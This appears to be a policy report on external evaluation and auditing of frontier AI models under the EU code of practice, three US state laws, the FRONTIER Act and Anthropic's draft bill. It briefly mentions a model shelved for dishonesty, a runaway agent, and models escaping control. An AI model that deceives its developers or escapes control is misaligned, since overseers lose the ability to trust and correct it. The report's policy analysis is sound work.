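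An incident channel requires more trust. To use it, a government might have to admit that a model from its own country had done something dangerous, and the warning could reveal what the model can do. The other government would also have trouble checking the account. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it could ask OpenAI for more records, but a foreign government would have only what the other side chose to send. The channel could still be useful in a crisis, when a quick warning, even an incomplete one, may stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack.

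Shared methods would be most useful for models that both sides can examine. If American testers report that a downloadable Chinese model is easy to hijack, Chinese testers can repeat the test and see whether they get the same result. They cannot do that with an unreleased American model, even with an agreed method.

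## Laws that require outside evaluation

When the law requires an outside evaluation, a developer cannot legally refuse the evaluator access. The law can also require the findings to be sent to a public authority and set penalties for developers that ignore them. Europe already has a limited requirement of this kind. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and Congress is considering a stronger requirement for the largest developers.

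### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to do this. Its lead drafters call it "a voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

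Companies that sign the code agree to have independent external evaluators test their models. The drafters discussed removing this requirement, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, but the final version kept it. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exceptions.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, based partly on comparable benchmark scores. This saves evaluators from repeating their work for every minor update. But models with similar scores can behave differently. For example, a capability benchmark might not have revealed the dishonesty that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

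The other exception applies when a developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The think tank interface had proposed allowing the exception only after a four-week search. It argued that making outside assessment the default would give new evaluators enough certainty to enter the market. If the exception is easy to get, demand for evaluators will stay low, and developers will continue to have trouble finding one.

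Signatories must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and protections before putting it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The office can learn about a problem before a launch this way, but the developer does not have to wait for its approval. Signatories have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

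Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaking the Act, however. A signatory that ignored the code's rule on outside evaluators would lose its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act, but the Commission might still have to prove a breach.

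To use these powers well, the AI Office needs people who can judge a technical argument about a frontier model. It has a contract with METR for advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. This gives METR some influence over how a regulator will judge developers, including companies that invite METR to evaluate their models. A developer might become more guarded with METR as a result.

### Three American state laws

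California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. All three place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Developer must describe its use of outside evaluators; no audit | Developer must describe its use of outside evaluators; no audit | The same description, plus a yearly independent audit |
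| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

A developer in California or New York can comply by stating that outsiders had little role in its tests. This might embarrass the company, but it does not give any evaluator access. Advocates pushed unsuccessfully for mandatory audits in both states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

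The law firm Cooley (2026) says the Illinois law shifts from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. The firm compares the law's audits to those that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. The Illinois House approved the bill 110 to 0, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

### The Illinois audits due from 2028

Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as one, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

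According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other apart from the audit fee, which cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that a client's power to replace its auditor can affect an audit more than such rules do.

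Auditors should have much better access than under most voluntary agreements. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI withheld its thresholds from METR. If a developer redacted such thresholds in its published framework, an Illinois auditor could read them and check whether the developer had followed them.

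The auditor must report whether the developer complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The report must also assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the government software supplier Carahsoft. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so the publicity from a bad report may hurt a developer more than the fines.

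Illinois also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This could help auditors, because employees may report problems that do not appear in the documents.

### The main bill before Congress

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

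The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, for any developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation.

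The licensed evaluator would judge whether a company's protections are good enough, including for models that it uses only internally. Under the bill, protections are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a weapon, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or certain other crimes committed by an unsupervised model.

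The process would work like this:

1. At least every six months, the evaluator sends a report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the evaluator what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
3. The evaluator has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response with the evaluator's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

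The government would get the report at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not block or delay an unwelcome finding. The developer could redact the public version to protect trade secrets or security, but it would have to describe and justify the redactions. Federal officials could read the full text and review any redaction they considered too broad.

Under the bill, a developer that failed to hire an evaluator, refused access or did not respond to a report could be fined up to $1 million a day. The bill does not list ignoring a recommendation as a violation, so a developer could respond to the report, disagree and change nothing, unless later regulations made the correction compulsory.

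If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend development, release or internal use of the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day.

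The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident or to check an evaluator's findings. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, the government could have required an evaluator to examine the safeguards that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation.

The bill's supporters see licensing as a flexible alternative to detailed rules. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that licensing uses specialists' expertise and the competition between them, while the Commerce Department sets the criteria and intervenes only in an emergency. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says that smaller companies avoid unnecessary red tape because the duties depend on how much a company spends.

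Critics doubt that the government could run such a system. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, predicts that the office will be underpowered and objects that it could raise the computing threshold for covered models but not lower it. That could become a serious gap if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. The bill replaced an earlier draft in which evaluators would have reported to CAISI, which already has experience testing models.

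Another objection is that the bill would override state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the first federal audits would be due at about the same time as those in Illinois, so little would be lost on audits. But states could no longer pass stronger rules of this kind if the federal office proved weak.

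### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the draft, which resembles the FRONTIER Act in many ways but gives the government less control over evaluators and models.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
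|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
| Warning of an imminent catastrophe | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, with a hearing and court review available | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Who sets standards for evaluators | The Commerce Department, through regulations | Nobody, unless Congress passes another law |
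| State laws on outside evaluation | Overridden | Overridden |

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI criticised the lack of a licence, predicting that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Developers would choose and pay their evaluators under both proposals, but under the FRONTIER Act an overly lenient evaluator could lose its licence.

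The court requirement was even more contentious. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

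Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the requirement as a protection against abuse, but accepted that the bar should not be so high that the government never uses the power. The fear of abuse has some basis, since the government used export controls in June to force two of Anthropic's models offline. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes two policy analysts who criticised the "arbitrary, unexplained deployment" of these controls and warned that it would make companies release models more slowly.

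But Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls. A court hearing might therefore not have protected Anthropic in June. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the government already blocks first and argues later, and would do better with a formal process that a developer could quickly challenge. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If that evaluator missed the danger, the department would have little evidence to show a judge.

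The better argument for leaving the decision to a court is that a mistaken order is certain to do harm, while evidence of catastrophic risk is often weak. For example, an official who wanted to block GPT-5.6 Sol could have picked the highest of METR's widely varying estimates of its time horizon. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by making orders expire and requiring the Secretary to justify them at a hearing. Its approach seems safer, because a dangerous model could do lasting damage while a court considered the case, whereas a wrongly blocked company could lose weeks of sales.

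Hashim, who criticized the draft, considered it better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, failures of containment and the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Cimino wanted to make clear that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei had not read the text and thought the team had exceeded its task.

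### Few evaluators and no agreed standard

The trade group CCIA has argued that no credible system of independent AI audits exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Auditors in Illinois have about 18 months from the law's signing to create one. The FRONTIER Act addresses the shortage by delaying the duty to hire a licensed evaluator until a year after the government licenses the first one that can take on a client, so the duty would never begin if no evaluator qualified.

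Expertise may be a bigger problem than staff numbers. Repeating METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic at five companies twice a year would take about six people. But they would cover only one type of risk, and they would need skills that developers pay very well for. The FRONTIER Act would let evaluators subcontract specialist work, so an accounting firm could handle the records and have a biosecurity group run the tests, while remaining responsible for the result.

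Applicants for a federal licence would also have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry, which would further reduce the number of eligible evaluators. Regulators would have to decide whether METR's free use of developers' models and Apollo Research's fees are compatible with independence. A very strict rule could exclude the most experienced evaluators.

It is also unclear what standards auditors should use. Illinois refers to generally accepted standards, but the International AI Safety Report found none for auditing frontier safety policies. The FRONTIER Act would let each applicant for an evaluator license propose its own tests and methods, subject to the Under Secretary's approval. This would allow evaluators to adopt better methods, but two licensed evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and a developer could choose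 the one whose methods suited it.

Licensed evaluators would also have to decide whether a model's benefits outweighed the risk of catastrophe, a judgement METR currently leaves to others. Technical expertise can inform that decision, but people who agree about the evidence may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

Liability could discourage good evaluators from applying for a licence. A nonprofit could not survive a lawsuit over a catastrophe that caused a billion dollars of damage. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed evaluators immune from such claims, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Evaluators would therefore face little legal risk for carelessness.

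The threat of losing their licences would partly make up for this. The government would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if a model that the evaluator had approved turned out to have inadequate protections. The evaluator could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer had failed to make. This exception would give evaluators a reason to report problems in writing, although it might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness.

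### Checking models as well as paperwork

An audit of whether a developer followed its own framework can be accurate and still miss the danger. Suppose a framework requires a hacking test before each release. The developer runs the test with poor prompts, the model fails the hacking tasks, and the developer records a reassuring result. The auditor finds that the developer did everything it had promised. A developer could also make audits easier to pass by promising less.

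Compliance audits are still useful because they can reveal that a company changed its thresholds after seeing test results or skipped a test before a rushed launch. But someone also needs to assess whether the framework is adequate and the tests are good. The Illinois law mainly covers compliance. The European code requires outsiders to test models, and the FRONTIER Act would require assessments of the largest developers' protections as well as audits of their compliance.

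One proposed remedy is to accredit evaluators. Under interface's proposal, the AI Office would check their competence, independence and integrity, partly so that developers feel safe sharing confidential information with them. Accreditation would also help companies distinguish capable new evaluators from opportunists. Critics usually object that accreditation protects established firms and outdated methods. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by requiring evaluators to keep their methods current and Congress's audit office to report every year on barriers to entering the market.

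Another proposal is for auditors to state how much assurance each audit provides. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels, ranging from a time-limited review to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer. A regulator could require a higher level for companies with more dangerous models. The objection is that the highest levels need access and methods that evaluators don't yet have, so a law that required them now would lead to either exemptions or inflated grades. A law could instead start with a level that evaluators can already reach and require them to state it in each report. This would make it harder for a developer to present a review of documents as a test of its models.
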